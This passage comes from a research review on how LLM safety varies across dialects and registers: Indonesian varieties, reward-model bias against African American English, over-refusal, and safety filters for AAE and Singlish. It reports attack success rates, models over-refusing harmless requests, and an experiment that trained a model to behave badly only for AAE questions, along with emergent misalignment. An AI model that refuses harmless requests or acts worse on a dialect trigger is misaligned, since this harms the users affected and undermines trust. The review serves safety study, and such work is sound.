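The average rate of unsafe responses was slightly higher in colloquial Indonesian (15.1%) than in formal Indonesian (13.9%). Eight models were less safe in colloquial Indonesian, one showed no change, and Sailor2 was safer.

For three models, the paper also gives the number of prompts that changed in each direction, which is enough for a McNemar test.

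| Model | Unsafe only in colloquial | Unsafe only in formal | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SahabatAI | 50 | 19 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 11 | 0.56 |
| Sailor2 | 32 | 69 | below 0.001 |

Register therefore affected SahabatAI and Sailor2 in opposite directions. Only Sailor2 was less safe in formal writing, whereas nearly every model in the Bengali study was. This adds to the suspicion that framing caused much of the Bengali gap, although the two studies used different languages and mostly different models.

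The gap between formal Indonesian and the regional languages is often much larger. SahabatAI, a model built for Indonesia, gave unsafe answers two and a half times as often in Sundanese as in formal Indonesian, and SEA-LION's rate more than doubled in both Javanese and Sundanese. GPT-4o's rate changed little in those two languages but doubled in Minangkabau. Half of that increase came from malicious uses, such as help with illegal activities, where unsafe answers rose from 7 to 32 out of 125. Because these are different languages, poor comprehension could contribute to the gap, which is less likely with colloquial Indonesian.

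### Training on formal Indonesian alone

The training experiment used the 2,014 formal prompts left over from the test set:

1. GPT-4o wrote a safe answer to each prompt. Its instructions were to reject prejudice firmly or decline the request, with an explanation.
2. The researchers kept a fifth of the pairs for validation, which left about 1,600 for training.
3. They fine-tuned each model for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data. They used LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.
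4. They ran the 500 test prompts again in every variety that the model supported.

Azmi and colleagues began with Sailor2 because it had the highest unsafe rate, and later added SEA-LION and SeaLLMs. One way to measure how far the training carried over is to compare the falls in percentage points:

share of the formal gain = fall in the other variety ÷ fall in formal Indonesian

For Sailor2 in colloquial Indonesian, this is 27.0 ÷ 33.2, or 81%. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

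| Sailor2 | Before (%) | After (%) | Fall (points) | Share of the formal gain (%) | Fall relative to starting rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 40.2 | 7.0 | 33.2 | 100 | 83 |
| Colloquial | 32.8 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 81 | 82 |
| Javanese | 39.2 | 9.0 | 30.2 | 91 | 77 |
| Sundanese | 35.6 | 9.0 | 26.6 | 80 | 75 |

Comparing falls in percentage points understates how well the training carried over to colloquial Indonesian. The unsafe rate there started at 32.8%, so it could not have matched the 33.2-point fall in formal Indonesian even if every answer had become safe. Relative falls give a fairer comparison. Training cut unsafe answers by 82% in colloquial Indonesian and 83% in formal Indonesian, so nearly all of the benefit carried over. By the same measure, at least 90% of the benefit carried over to Javanese and Sundanese.

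The other two models started with fewer unsafe answers.

| Model | Variety | Before (%) | After (%) | Fall relative to starting rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | Formal | 11.0 | 3.4 | 69 |
| SEA-LION | Colloquial | 14.0 | 4.2 | 70 |
| SEA-LION | Javanese | 25.0 | 11.0 | 56 |
| SEA-LION | Sundanese | 25.8 | 14.2 | 45 |
| SeaLLMs | Formal | 7.2 | 5.8 | 19 |
| SeaLLMs | Colloquial | 9.2 | 2.8 | 70 |
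| SeaLLMs | Javanese | 14.0 | 7.0 | 50 |

Safety training in SEA-LION also transfers fully to colloquial Indonesian, but less well to the regional languages. Its formal Indonesian and Sundanese rates both fell, but the Sundanese rate rose from 2.3 times the formal rate before training to 4.2 times afterwards. Training only on formal Indonesian would therefore have made SEA-LION safer for everyone but left Sundanese speakers at a greater relative disadvantage.

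SeaLLMs improved more in colloquial Indonesian and Javanese than in formal Indonesian, the variety used in its safety training. Its change in formal Indonesian is the only one in either table that is not statistically significant, so expressing its other gains as a share of that one would mean little. The researchers used a different learning rate for each model, which may explain some of the differences between models.

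### Better judgement or more refusals

This training risks making the model refuse harmless requests, because every training prompt was harmful and came with a safe answer. In the Hausa study by Lemofouet and colleagues, a model refused about a quarter of harmless requests after supervised fine-tuning.

Azmi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for oversensitivity, but they ran six Indonesian benchmarks before and after training. Sailor2's scores changed by less than one point, and SEA-LION's largest loss was 2.8 points. In these benchmarks, the model chooses among given answers, so they would not show whether it had started refusing open questions. *Lost in Refusal* measures over-refusal with about 250 safe prompts per language. Researchers could do the same in colloquial Indonesian and the regional languages.

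Another weakness is that GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so a model that had picked up GPT-4o's way of declining may have scored better for that reason. Training on these answers may also have made Sailor2 less wordy, which would lower its unsafe rate under these rules even if its judgement had not improved.

### Similar prompts and local norms

The test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts. QwQ-32B had produced many of the Indonesian-specific ones in batches of up to 50 from shared examples, so some test prompts probably closely resemble prompts in the training set. The colloquial and regional versions are translations of those test prompts. The experiment therefore shows that safety training carries over to new language varieties when the kinds of request are familiar. Researchers could test whether it also carries over to unfamiliar requests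 by leaving whole categories of harm out of the training data.

Of the 500 test prompts, 123 concern sensitivities specific to Indonesia. An answer counts as unsafe if it supports separatism, departs from the values of Pancasila (Indonesia's founding state philosophy), presents the supernatural as fact or gives only one side of a historical controversy. Some of these answers would be ordinary political or religious speech in another country.

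The transfer does not depend on these prompts. Without them, Sailor2's unsafe answers still fell by 83% in formal Indonesian, 78% in colloquial Indonesian and Javanese, and 76% in Sundanese. The drop was largest for leaks of private or sensitive information and malicious uses, which most countries would recognise as harms. Unsafe answers in these two categories combined fell from 75 to 1 in formal Indonesian, from 54 to 1 in colloquial Indonesian, from 74 to 6 in Javanese and from 65 to 4 in Sundanese. Unsafe answers involving misinformation fell by only about half in each variety.

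The experiment also did not compare formal Indonesian with other training data. Sailor2 was about as unsafe in formal Indonesian as in anything else, which suggests that it had little effective safety training beforehand. English safety examples might have helped it just as much. All three models are small, and a stronger model that already refuses reliably in the standard variety may have failures in dialect that more standard examples would not fix.

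### A 2026 follow-up without retraining

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, reused the IndoSafety prompts with a different method. Koto worked on both papers. Across the five varieties, Qwen2.5 7B refused only 6.0% of the harmful prompts, Gemma 2 9B 14.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 16.2%. Yet Azmi and colleagues had rated only 4.4% of Gemma's answers to formal prompts unsafe, so most of its "safe" answers were probably not refusals. Some may have corrected a false premise, which is often the best response to these questions, and others may have been vague or irrelevant.

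Aziz and colleagues changed the models' activations without retraining the models. They computed a direction in the activations much as Wang and colleagues did, using ten widely used languages that did not include Indonesian. If a small classifier labelled a new prompt harmful based on its activations, the researchers added the direction to encourage a refusal. Otherwise, they removed the direction.

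Refusals rose to 68.1% for Qwen, 88.7% for Gemma and 60.4% for Llama, and the classifier missed only about 5% of the harmful prompts. The models' activations therefore usually indicated that a prompt was harmful, even when the models did not refuse it. This may explain the results of Azmi and colleagues. If harmful prompts in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese already produce similar activations, training in one of them could link those activations to safer answers in all of them.

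The published refusal rates combine all five varieties, so they do not show whether the method works equally well in each. Over-refusal is also largely untested. IndoSafety has no matching harmless prompts, so Aziz and colleagues tested the classifier on translations of everyday instructions. These are much easier to tell apart from harmful requests than, for example, a neutral question about the history of separatism in Papua.

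## Dialect bias in the reward models used for training

Azmi and colleagues made models safer by training them on examples of safe answers. Developers usually follow that step with preference training, which relies on a reward model's scores. If those scores depend on dialect, the model being trained may learn that bias. Most of the reward models tested so far score African American English (AAE) and mainstream American English differently. But which dialect scores higher varies with the task and with how researchers produced the AAE text, and none of the studies measured whether the difference affects refusals.

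### How preferences become scores

If r(x, A) is a reward model's score for answer A to prompt x, and B is another answer to the same prompt, the usual assumption (the Bradley-Terry model) is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

where σ again turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores so that this probability is high for the answers people actually preferred. The developer then has the main model write several answers to each prompt and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

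Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut that trains the main model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model still contains an implicit score for each answer:

score = log [ probability of the answer after training ÷ probability before training ]

Suppose a user asks when tea is ready, and a model drafts two answers. One is "The tea is ready when it is dark." The other is "The tea ready when it dark", which leaves out "is", as AAE grammar allows. The advice is identical, but a biased reward model might score the first 2.0 and the second 1.5, which means it predicts that people would prefer the mainstream answer σ(0.5) = 62% of the time. Some training methods compare each score with the average for the prompt, here 1.75. The mainstream answer is 0.25 above the average and the AAE answer is 0.25 below it, so training makes the mainstream answer more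 likely and the AAE answer less likely. After thousands of such prompts, the model would learn to avoid AAE grammar.

This bias affects how the model writes. Whether the model learns to refuse harmful requests written in AAE depends on how the reward model scores a refusal compared with a harmful answer to the same request. The scores in the next table are invented, and both answers are in mainstream English.

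| Dialect of the request | Refusal | Harmful answer | Margin for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream English | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| AAE, if both scores fall | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| AAE, if only the refusal's score falls | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If both scores fall by the same amount, the margin stays at 1.5. Training mainly compares answers to the same request, so the model would still learn to refuse. A reward model can therefore have a clear dialect bias that doesn't affect safety. If only the refusal's score falls, the margin drops by more than half and training rewards refusal less strongly.

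### Answers rewritten in AAE

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters, including five DPO models. It started with the 1,843 prompts without computer code in RewardBench, a public collection in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer.

A program converted each prompt and both answers into AAE. It first applied ten grammar rules from VALUE, a forerunner of Multi-VALUE, and then ten spelling rules from PhonATe that imitate pronunciation. AAE speakers had found each grammar rule acceptable in at least 91.4% of cases. Students who spoke AAE rated PhonATe's output at 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

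A reward model is correct on a pair if it scores the preferred answer higher. All 17 models were less accurate in AAE than in mainstream English, by four percentage points on average. The drop was significant for 12 of them (McNemar test, corrected for multiple comparisons). InternLM2 20B, the most accurate model in mainstream English, fell from 89% to 85% in AAE. The largest drop was seven points.

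One likely cause is a lack of AAE in the training data. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the public datasets used to train these reward models and found an average AAE score of 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for a collection of real AAE texts. But the classifier also gave the converted answers a score of only 0.10, so they may not have been very close to real AAE either.

The conversion itself probably caused some of the errors. In one published example, a user asks for a partner's phone PIN. The preferred answer is a refusal several sentences long, and the program altered words throughout it, producing phrases such as "deh owner of deh device". The rejected answer, "1234", stayed the same. The reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English and "1234" higher in AAE. It may have missed the privacy problem in the AAE version, or it may only have penalised the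 odd spelling, which appeared only in the refusal.

In three of the eight published examples, the reward model switched to preferring a harmful answer, and in three others it switched to preferring a needless refusal. In one of those refusal cases, it preferred a one-line refusal to a long explanation of what identity theft is. The paper does not report overall accuracy on safety prompts, so these examples do not show which kind of error was more common.

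The researchers also compared the scores of AAE and mainstream versions of the same text. They report Cohen's d, which divides the average difference by a measure of how much the values vary. On the converted text, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. The researchers also tested 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets by AAE users with mainstream rewrites. On these pairs, nine models scored the AAE version significantly higher, six scored the mainstream version significantly higher, and two showed no clear difference.

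Both tests are imperfect because reward models do not normally score tweets without a prompt. But the consistent preference for mainstream English appeared only in machine-converted text, so part of it is probably a preference for ordinary spelling.

Mire and colleagues also tested whether the reward models score answers higher when they match the user's dialect. All 17 models scored mainstream answers higher than AAE ones, both for AAE prompts (d between 0.34 and 0.85) and for mainstream prompts (0.39 to 0.96). Training with these scores would therefore steer answers to AAE users away from their dialect. This test used the same converted text, so it probably overstates the effect. Some AAE users may also prefer mainstream answers. The paper cites a study in which AAE speakers considered an AAE chatbot less trustworthy than a standard one and less suited to its role.

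### Comparing texts side by side

Preference data often come from a language model that compares answers, and comparison may increase dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three chat models rate 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) and their standard English rewrites on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the AAE versions more negatively, and the gap widened when they were shown both versions together.

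A model with this bias would be poor at comparing an answer in AAE with one in mainstream English. But rating the traits of a tweet is different from judging whether an answer is helpful or safe. Pairs of answers that differ in dialect are also probably rare in preference data.

### Questions rewritten in AAE

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang changed the question and kept the answer the same. The test used an adapted version of ReDial, the benchmark for which Lin and colleagues had AAE speakers rewrite reasoning problems. Ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters scored the correct answer to each of 1,200 problems, once after the standard question and once after the AAE question:

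gap = r(standard question, answer) − r(AAE question, answer)

A positive gap means the answer scored higher after the standard question. Reward models use different scales, so the last column below gives each average gap divided by the spread of the gaps, calculated from the published t-values.

| Reward model | Average gap | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.48 | +0.42 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B, from the base model | +0.41 | +0.35 |
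| Skywork Qwen 4B | +0.32 | +0.22 |
| QRM Llama 8B | +0.01 | +0.14 |
| Ai2 Llama 70B | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Skywork Llama 3B | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| QRM Gemma 27B | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B, from the instruction-tuned model | −0.19 | −0.31 |

Eight of the ten gaps are statistically significant; the exceptions are those for Skywork Gemma 27B and Skywork Llama 3B. Of the eight, five favour standard questions and three favour AAE.

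The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built one of its two Llama 8B models from Meta's base model and the other from Meta's instruction-tuned version. The gap is +0.41 for the first and −0.19 for the second, and the standardised gaps are nearly equal in size. Instruction tuning before reward training may have reversed the bias, but this is a single pair of finished models, and Yang did not train any models to test the cause. The 70B model also started from an instruction-tuned version and slightly favoured standard questions.

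The direction also changed with the task. Across the ten models, the average gap was +0.43 for coding problems, −0.08 for logic, −0.14 for planning and a non-significant +0.04 for maths. Models with wide scoring scales count for more in these averages, but Yang reports that every model switched direction between tasks. There is no obvious reason why a reward model should favour standard English for coding and AAE for planning.

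Yang concludes that reward models are too inconsistent to correct the dialect gaps left by pretraining. That seems right, but the results do not show that reward models would widen those gaps. Each question was paired with only one answer, so the experiment could not measure whether the reward model still preferred a correct answer to a wrong one. If the scores of all answers to a question in African American English shift together, the shift mostly cancels out in training.

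### Single words and whole texts

To test whether reward models penalise dialect words themselves, Yang also collected tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and tokens found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The reward models scored each token as a complete answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.

On average, the reward models scored tokens found only in a dialect higher than standard ones, by 0.55 points across five dialects and by 0.50 for African American English (AAE) alone. Nine of the ten models scored AAE tokens higher, and the tenth scored them only very slightly lower. Among the other dialects, the clearest exception was Skywork Gemma 27B, which scored tokens found only in Indian English lower than standard ones.

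This suggests that reward models do not lower a text's score simply because it contains dialect words. It is weaker evidence that they give higher scores to dialect words, because the words in the two lists differ in meaning. "Calculate" and "regardless" are odd answers in any dialect to a question about the greatest thing ever. Many tokens are also fragments of words. A fairer test would compare words with the same meaning, such as "lil" and "little".

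The token results help explain why the two AAE studies differ. A reward model's score depends on the whole text, including its spelling, task and prompt. AAE answers generated by rules scored consistently lower, while human-written AAE text got mixed results in both studies. The evidence that reward models score AAE inconsistently is therefore stronger than the evidence that they generally score it lower.

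### Whether the bias reaches the trained model

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), an early study, found that training after pretraining can widen the gaps between dialects, but that preference training was not the main cause. The study compared open models before and after each stage of this training. The models had to work out the secret word from conversations in a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English.

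Before supervised fine-tuning, the base models got about 5% to 8% right in every variety of English. Fine-tuning one Mistral model raised accuracy by 29.3 percentage points in American English, 20.3 in Nigerian English and 15.2 in Indian English. Across the models, the gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference training then changed the results only a little, although it significantly improved one model's accuracy in American English.

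Fine-tuning did not necessarily create the whole gap. The model may already have understood American English better, but the difference would have been hard to see before it learned the game, because it failed more than 90% of the time in every variety.

Ryan and colleagues also found a reward-model bias that did not carry over to the trained model. The Starling reward model scored 99.4% of other countries below the United States on a set of opinion questions, but the chat model trained with it ranked countries much as its base model did. The researchers think this was because the preference training included few such questions.

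The same could happen with dialect. A reward model can penalise AAE answers or misjudge answers to AAE requests only if such answers and requests appear in training. If both are rare, its bias may have little effect. But the main model would then get almost no direct practice in refusing harmful AAE requests, so its safety in AAE would depend on what it had learned from other varieties.

Training that deliberately rewards dialect does change how a model writes. Painter and colleagues used DPO with the dialect version of each answer as preferred and the standard version as rejected. They also tried GRPO, with a reward weighted 80% towards dialect features and 20% towards preserving meaning. GRPO produced the fewest recognisable dialect features, even though it optimised for the dialect reward most aggressively. A reward model's preferences therefore don't reliably predict how the trained model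 will write.

### Preference scores and refusals

Preference training can greatly change how often a model refuses. In the Hausa study by Lemofouet and colleagues, a model fine-tuned only on the best-quality examples refused 40.5% of harmless prompts, and direct preference optimization (DPO) cut this to 11%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model went back to giving garbled answers, as happened in the study's other training run.

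The closest evidence on how preference scores relate to safety compares languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured how strongly three models favoured a safe answer over an unsafe one:

margin = average log-probability per token of the safe answer − the same average for the unsafe answer

They calculated this for 100 safety questions in six languages and compared it with each model's ASR. These are the results for two of the models.

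| Language | Llama 3.1 8B margin | Llama 3.1 8B ASR (%) | Qwen2.5 7B margin | Qwen2.5 7B ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9 | 1.87 | 13 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22 | 1.81 | 9 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15 | 0.78 | 20 |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50 | 0.69 | 21 |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55 | 0.14 | 69 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57 | 0.20 | 98 |

Languages with smaller margins generally had higher attack success rates. This link is partly built into the measure, because the margin comes from the model's own probabilities rather than from a separate reward model. A model that assigns relatively high probability to unsafe answers will tend to write more of them.

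A training experiment by Zhao and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They trained Llama to bring its margin for safe answers in six other languages closer to its margin in English. Its average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 31.9% to 6.0%, and its rate in Swahili fell from 37.8% to 10.8%. Ordinary DPO on the same data reduced the average to 14.7% but left Swahili almost unchanged at 37.1%. The researchers count irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so some of the improvement may come from clearer refusals. Still, the result suggests this margin is worth measuring in dialects too.

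The studies of African American English (AAE) did not isolate how the dialect of a request affects a reward model's preference between answering and refusing. Mire and colleagues came closest because they used RewardBench, which includes safety prompts, but they changed the dialect of the answers along with that of the requests. Their results are a reason to test refusals in AAE, but they do not establish that reward models make AAE users more likely to get harmful answers or needless refusals.

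A direct test would start with harmful requests that AAE speakers had written in both varieties. Each request would have the same refusal and the same harmful answer, both in mainstream English. The quantity to measure is

change in margin = [r(AAE request, refusal) − r(AAE request, harmful answer)] − [r(standard request, refusal) − r(standard request, harmful answer)]

A negative value would mean that the reward model favours refusal less when the request is in AAE. Any shift that affects both answers equally cancels out. Harmless requests, each paired with a refusal and a helpful answer, would show whether the reward model also favours needless refusals in AAE. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) already used part of this method, having five reward models score different kinds of response to the same query, including different styles of refusal.

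Researchers would then need to train a model to see whether the bias carries over. They could adapt the method of Yoon and colleagues, who trained two copies of Qwen3 8B on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then added 20,000 English safety examples for one copy and 20,000 ordinary examples for the other. Any consistent difference between the copies could be attributed to the added examples. To test for dialect bias, researchers would train both copies on the same prompts, but use the original reward model for one and a version corrected for dialect bias for the other. If the copy trained with the original reward model refused harmful AAE requests less reliably, or harmless ones more often, that reward model would be at least partly responsible.

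Correcting the reward model may be difficult. Kondapally and colleagues trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the gap for some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but the improvement was less consistent when the models were given both versions together.

No published study appears to have run this experiment for AAE or any other dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) measures refusals by dialect, but only in finished models, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning and the reward model. The experiment would also need many AAE requests among its training prompts. Otherwise the two reward models would have few chances to score an AAE request differently, and finding no difference between the copies would mean little.

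## Refusals and filters faced with African American English and Singlish

*Dialect vs Demographics* measures how often a finished model refuses requests written in African American English (AAE) or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, which borrows words and grammar from Malay, Tamil and several Chinese languages. It reports that Gemma 3 12B refused far less often when users wrote in dialect than when they stated their race or nationality. But all the requests were ordinary, and the model did about as well with plain standard English as with AAE.

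### Stating an identity and writing in dialect

The researchers took 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". They asked Gemma and Qwen3-VL 8B for a one-sentence response to each opening, using six different instructions. Three instructions, all in standard English, introduced the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who works as a sales executive. The other three had no self-description and were in AAE, Singlish or standard English. The Wikipedia text stayed the same, so only the instruction was in dialect. The models gave over 24,000 responses in total.

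Qwen never refused. These are Gemma's results for 2,201 prompts per instruction.

| Instruction | Counted as refusals (%) | Explicit refusals (number) |
|---|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 28.9 | 7 |
| User says he is White | 20.7 | 15 |
| User says he is Singaporean | 18.8 | 6 |
| AAE, no self-description | 5.4 | 3 |
| Standard English, no self-description | 4.5 | 5 |
| Singlish, no self-description | 0.8 | 2 |

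The paper calls the lower rates in dialect a "dialect jailbreak", but Gemma's rate was slightly higher in AAE than in standard English without a self-description (119 responses against 100). Leaving out the self-description is therefore enough to explain the whole fall from 28.9%. The paper's statistical model obscures this by grouping the plain standard English instruction with the two dialects as "implicit" prompts. Only Singlish had a clearly lower rate than plain standard English, and that result is based on a single Singlish instruction.

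The researchers identified these responses by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", "please provide" and "I don't understand". About 98% of the 1,743 responses they counted were "soft" refusals, mostly requests for the rest of the text, which is a reasonable reply to half a sentence. The researchers argue that unclear prompts cannot explain the differences, because every instruction came with the same openings. But the instruction may change how the model interprets an opening. For example, half a sentence about anarchism may look more like an incomplete paste when the user is a sales executive. The researchers could have tested this with a self-description that gave a job but no race.

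The three self-descriptions allow a cleaner comparison because they differ in only one word. Gemma failed to complete 637 sentences for the Black user, 455 for the White user and 414 for the Singaporean user. This is a difference in service even if safety training did not cause it. The difference could also persist across conversations, because some chat services store facts about a user and supply them to the model later.

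### Less protection or better service

Completing a Wikipedia sentence is harmless, so every refusal in this experiment was an over-refusal, and fewer refusals meant better service. The experiment included no harmful requests, so it could not show a loss of protection, which would appear as more help with such requests. The researchers say they do not know whether the effect extends to malicious requests.

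The researchers' evidence for weaker protection is the tone of the answers. A classifier estimated how negatively each response portrayed its subject, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. Compared with plain standard English, the result was 0.006 higher in AAE and 0.016 higher in Singlish. Differences this small would be hard for a reader to notice. A more negative answer may also be more accurate, for example about a politician who went to prison. The paper uses one such politician to illustrate how blunt the dialect answers were, but one of the phrases it quotes comes from Qwen's answer to the plain standard English instruction, and Gemma's Singlish answer does not mention the criminal case.

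In a much smaller test, a researcher put whole questions into standard English and AAE and collected ten answers to each version from Qwen2.5 14B. GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment, meaning roughly how well they fit human values and interests. The scores were almost the same for both varieties. The questions were open-ended, such as how to make money quickly, so this test also provides little evidence about clearly harmful requests.

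The follow-up used a version of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice in standard English. Such training can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. On most of the questions, the fine-tuned model scored better in AAE than in standard English. The bad behaviour had apparently carried over only partly to a dialect missing from the training data, much as the narrow-coverage hypothesis predicts for refusals. However, there were too few questions to give much confidence in this result.

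The researcher then trained the model on about 7,000 examples, half with good answers to standard English questions and half with bad answers to AAE ones. Afterward, it behaved considerably worse in AAE. A model can therefore learn to behave differently depending on dialect, although the experiment gives no evidence that ordinary safety training teaches it to.

### Image filters that err in different directions

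Separate filters have a longer record of mishandling AAE. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) cites studies from 2017 and 2019 in which moderation systems flagged AAE as offensive. The paper also examines filters that check prompts for image generators, and finds that they blocked harmless prompts and let harmful ones through.

They started with 2,216 harmful image prompts and 2,400 harmless ones based on photo captions. GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in AAE, Chicano English, Singlish, Indian English and Jamaican English, which made 23,080 dialect prompts. The researchers then ran three filters:

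- NSFW-T, a small open classifier
- LatentGuard, which compares a prompt's embedding with those of known harmful concepts
- OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial service

Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful prompts flagged, then the percentage of harmless ones, calculated from the published differences.

| Variety | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 71.6 / 15.6 | 37.3 / 3.8 | 30.0 / 0.2 |
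| AAE | 88.1 / 32.4 | 52.4 / 8.1 | 26.9 / 0.1 |
| Chicano English | 76.1 / 43.8 | 45.2 / 2.8 | 28.2 / 0.2 |
| Singlish | 74.1 / 21.3 | 41.9 / 8.6 | 28.5 / 0.3 |
| Indian English | 69.4 / 15.7 | 34.6 / 1.3 | 29.8 / 0.2 |
| Jamaican English | 73.2 / 8.0 | 41.7 / 6.5 | 25.4 / 0.2 |

NSFW-T flagged about 17 percentage points more of both harmful and harmless prompts in AAE than in standard English. The dialect seems to raise its score whatever the prompt depicts, so the filter would block many more ordinary prompts from AAE users. OpenAI's filter caught slightly fewer harmful prompts in AAE, though it missed 70% of harmful prompts even in standard English. LatentGuard caught more harmful prompts in dialect, which the paper oddly calls "over-flagging" even though a filter should catch them. The problem is the extra flags on harmless prompts.

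Indian English made little difference to any of the filters. A single figure for "non-standard English" would therefore hide a good deal.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until their embeddings were as far from the originals as those of the dialect versions. With typos, NSFW-T flagged almost exactly as many harmless prompts as before, so unfamiliar spelling does not explain its false alarms in AAE. It explains more for the other two filters. LatentGuard's false alarms rose 4.3 points in AAE, and typos accounted for 3.1 of those points. OpenAI's detection rate fell 4.6 points in Jamaican English, and typos accounted for 2.8.

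The typo test does not control for rewording. In one harmless example, the standard prompt is a list of phrases about a boy on a skateboard, and the AAE version adds that the boy is doing "a sick jump trick and stuff". NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The cause may be the dialect, the slang word "sick", or the change from a list to something closer to a sentence. The harmless Chicano prompts, which had the most false alarms, also differed most from their originals. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.61, barely above the 0.56 for two different prompts from the same category.

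An automatic check suggested that the dialect prompts kept their basic meaning. Another model translated them back into standard English, and a judge gave 95% of them the same harm rating as the originals, but no native speakers reviewed the dialect text. The researchers also ran OpenAI's filter on the back-translations. Its decisions on the back-translation and the original matched in 97.8% of the harmful pairs, so rewording alone is unlikely to explain the whole fall in its detection rate. They report no such test for NSFW-T or LatentGuard, so rewording could still explain some of those filters' false alarms.

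On its own, the image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, produced harmful images about as often in every variety. The choice of safeguard made more difference. PromptGuard, which adds learned safety instructions to the prompt's embedding, noticeably distorted about 20% of harmless images for standard prompts and 40% to 50% for dialect prompts. The rate was 39.7% even for Indian English, which again suggests that rewording contributed. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image during generation, distorted less than 1% in every variety but was much less effective at stopping harmful images. Depending on the dialect and the image classifier, 54% to 88% of the images that had been harmful without it were still harmful with it, compared with 1% to 15% for PromptGuard.

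OpenAI's filter also caught fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian (24.1%) than in standard German (31.9%), and fewer in Egyptian Arabic (25.2%) than in Modern Standard Arabic (27.7%).

### Retraining with a few dialect examples

To find out whether the training data caused the false alarms, Kim and colleagues trained new classifiers with NSFW-T's architecture. They varied the share of standard English but kept the total number of prompts fixed. All versions of a prompt went into the same set, either training or test.

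They also tried two ways of making better use of scarce dialect data. Both divide the examples into 12 groups, one for each combination of variety and label (harmful or harmless). Group-balanced sampling draws equally from every group in each training step, so the classifier meets the few dialect examples again and again. GroupDRO adds a different training goal:

- ordinary loss = average loss over all the examples in the step
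- GroupDRO loss = average loss in whichever group is doing worst

These are averages over ten training runs. The last column is the average difference in false alarms between a dialect and standard English.

| Training data and method | Accuracy in the worst group (%) | False-alarm gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English only | 68.2 | 11.5 |
| 99.5% standard, ordinary training | 84.6 | 5.2 |
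| 99.5% standard, balanced sampling | 90.8 | 3.0 |
| 99.5% standard, GroupDRO | 91.5 | 2.9 |
| 99.0% standard, ordinary training | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 99.95 | 0.0 |

The researchers recommend balanced sampling when dialect data are very scarce. It may well help, but the evidence is weak because worst-group accuracy in the 99.5% rows had a standard deviation of 17 to 20 points between runs, and balanced sampling added only 6 points.

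Adding dialect examples had a much clearer effect. A 1% share of the roughly 4,150 training prompts, or about 42 prompts across all five dialects, was enough to remove nearly the whole gap. Varied training data had a similar benefit for the Bengali classifier that Kabir and colleagues trained.

A real filter would probably need many more examples. The harmful and harmless prompts here came from two different collections, and a classifier that scores almost 100% may have learned to tell the collections apart. One model also wrote all the dialect text, so the classifier could learn that model's habits from a few examples. Human writing in AAE varies much more.

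### Why English filters miss Singlish

Two kinds of Singlish words are difficult for filters. Some are harmful but look harmless to anyone without local knowledge, such as a slur for Indian nationals that comes from the acronym of a trade agreement between Singapore and India. Others combine languages, such as "chionging", which adds an English ending to a Chinese word for rushing. A filter trained on American text may have had no examples of either kind.

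Filters can also make the opposite error and flag harmless exaggeration. A Singaporean who talks about jumping onto the MRT track (the MRT is the city's rail system) may only be expressing frustration, but most filters treat the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm, according to *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Such a message is hard to judge without context. Blocking it every time will often be a mistake, but somebody could mean it literally, so a filter that always ignores it may miss a person who needs help.

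### Building LionGuard from local text

Foo and Khoo (2024), in *LionGuard*, built a filter for Singlish at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They worked in four steps:

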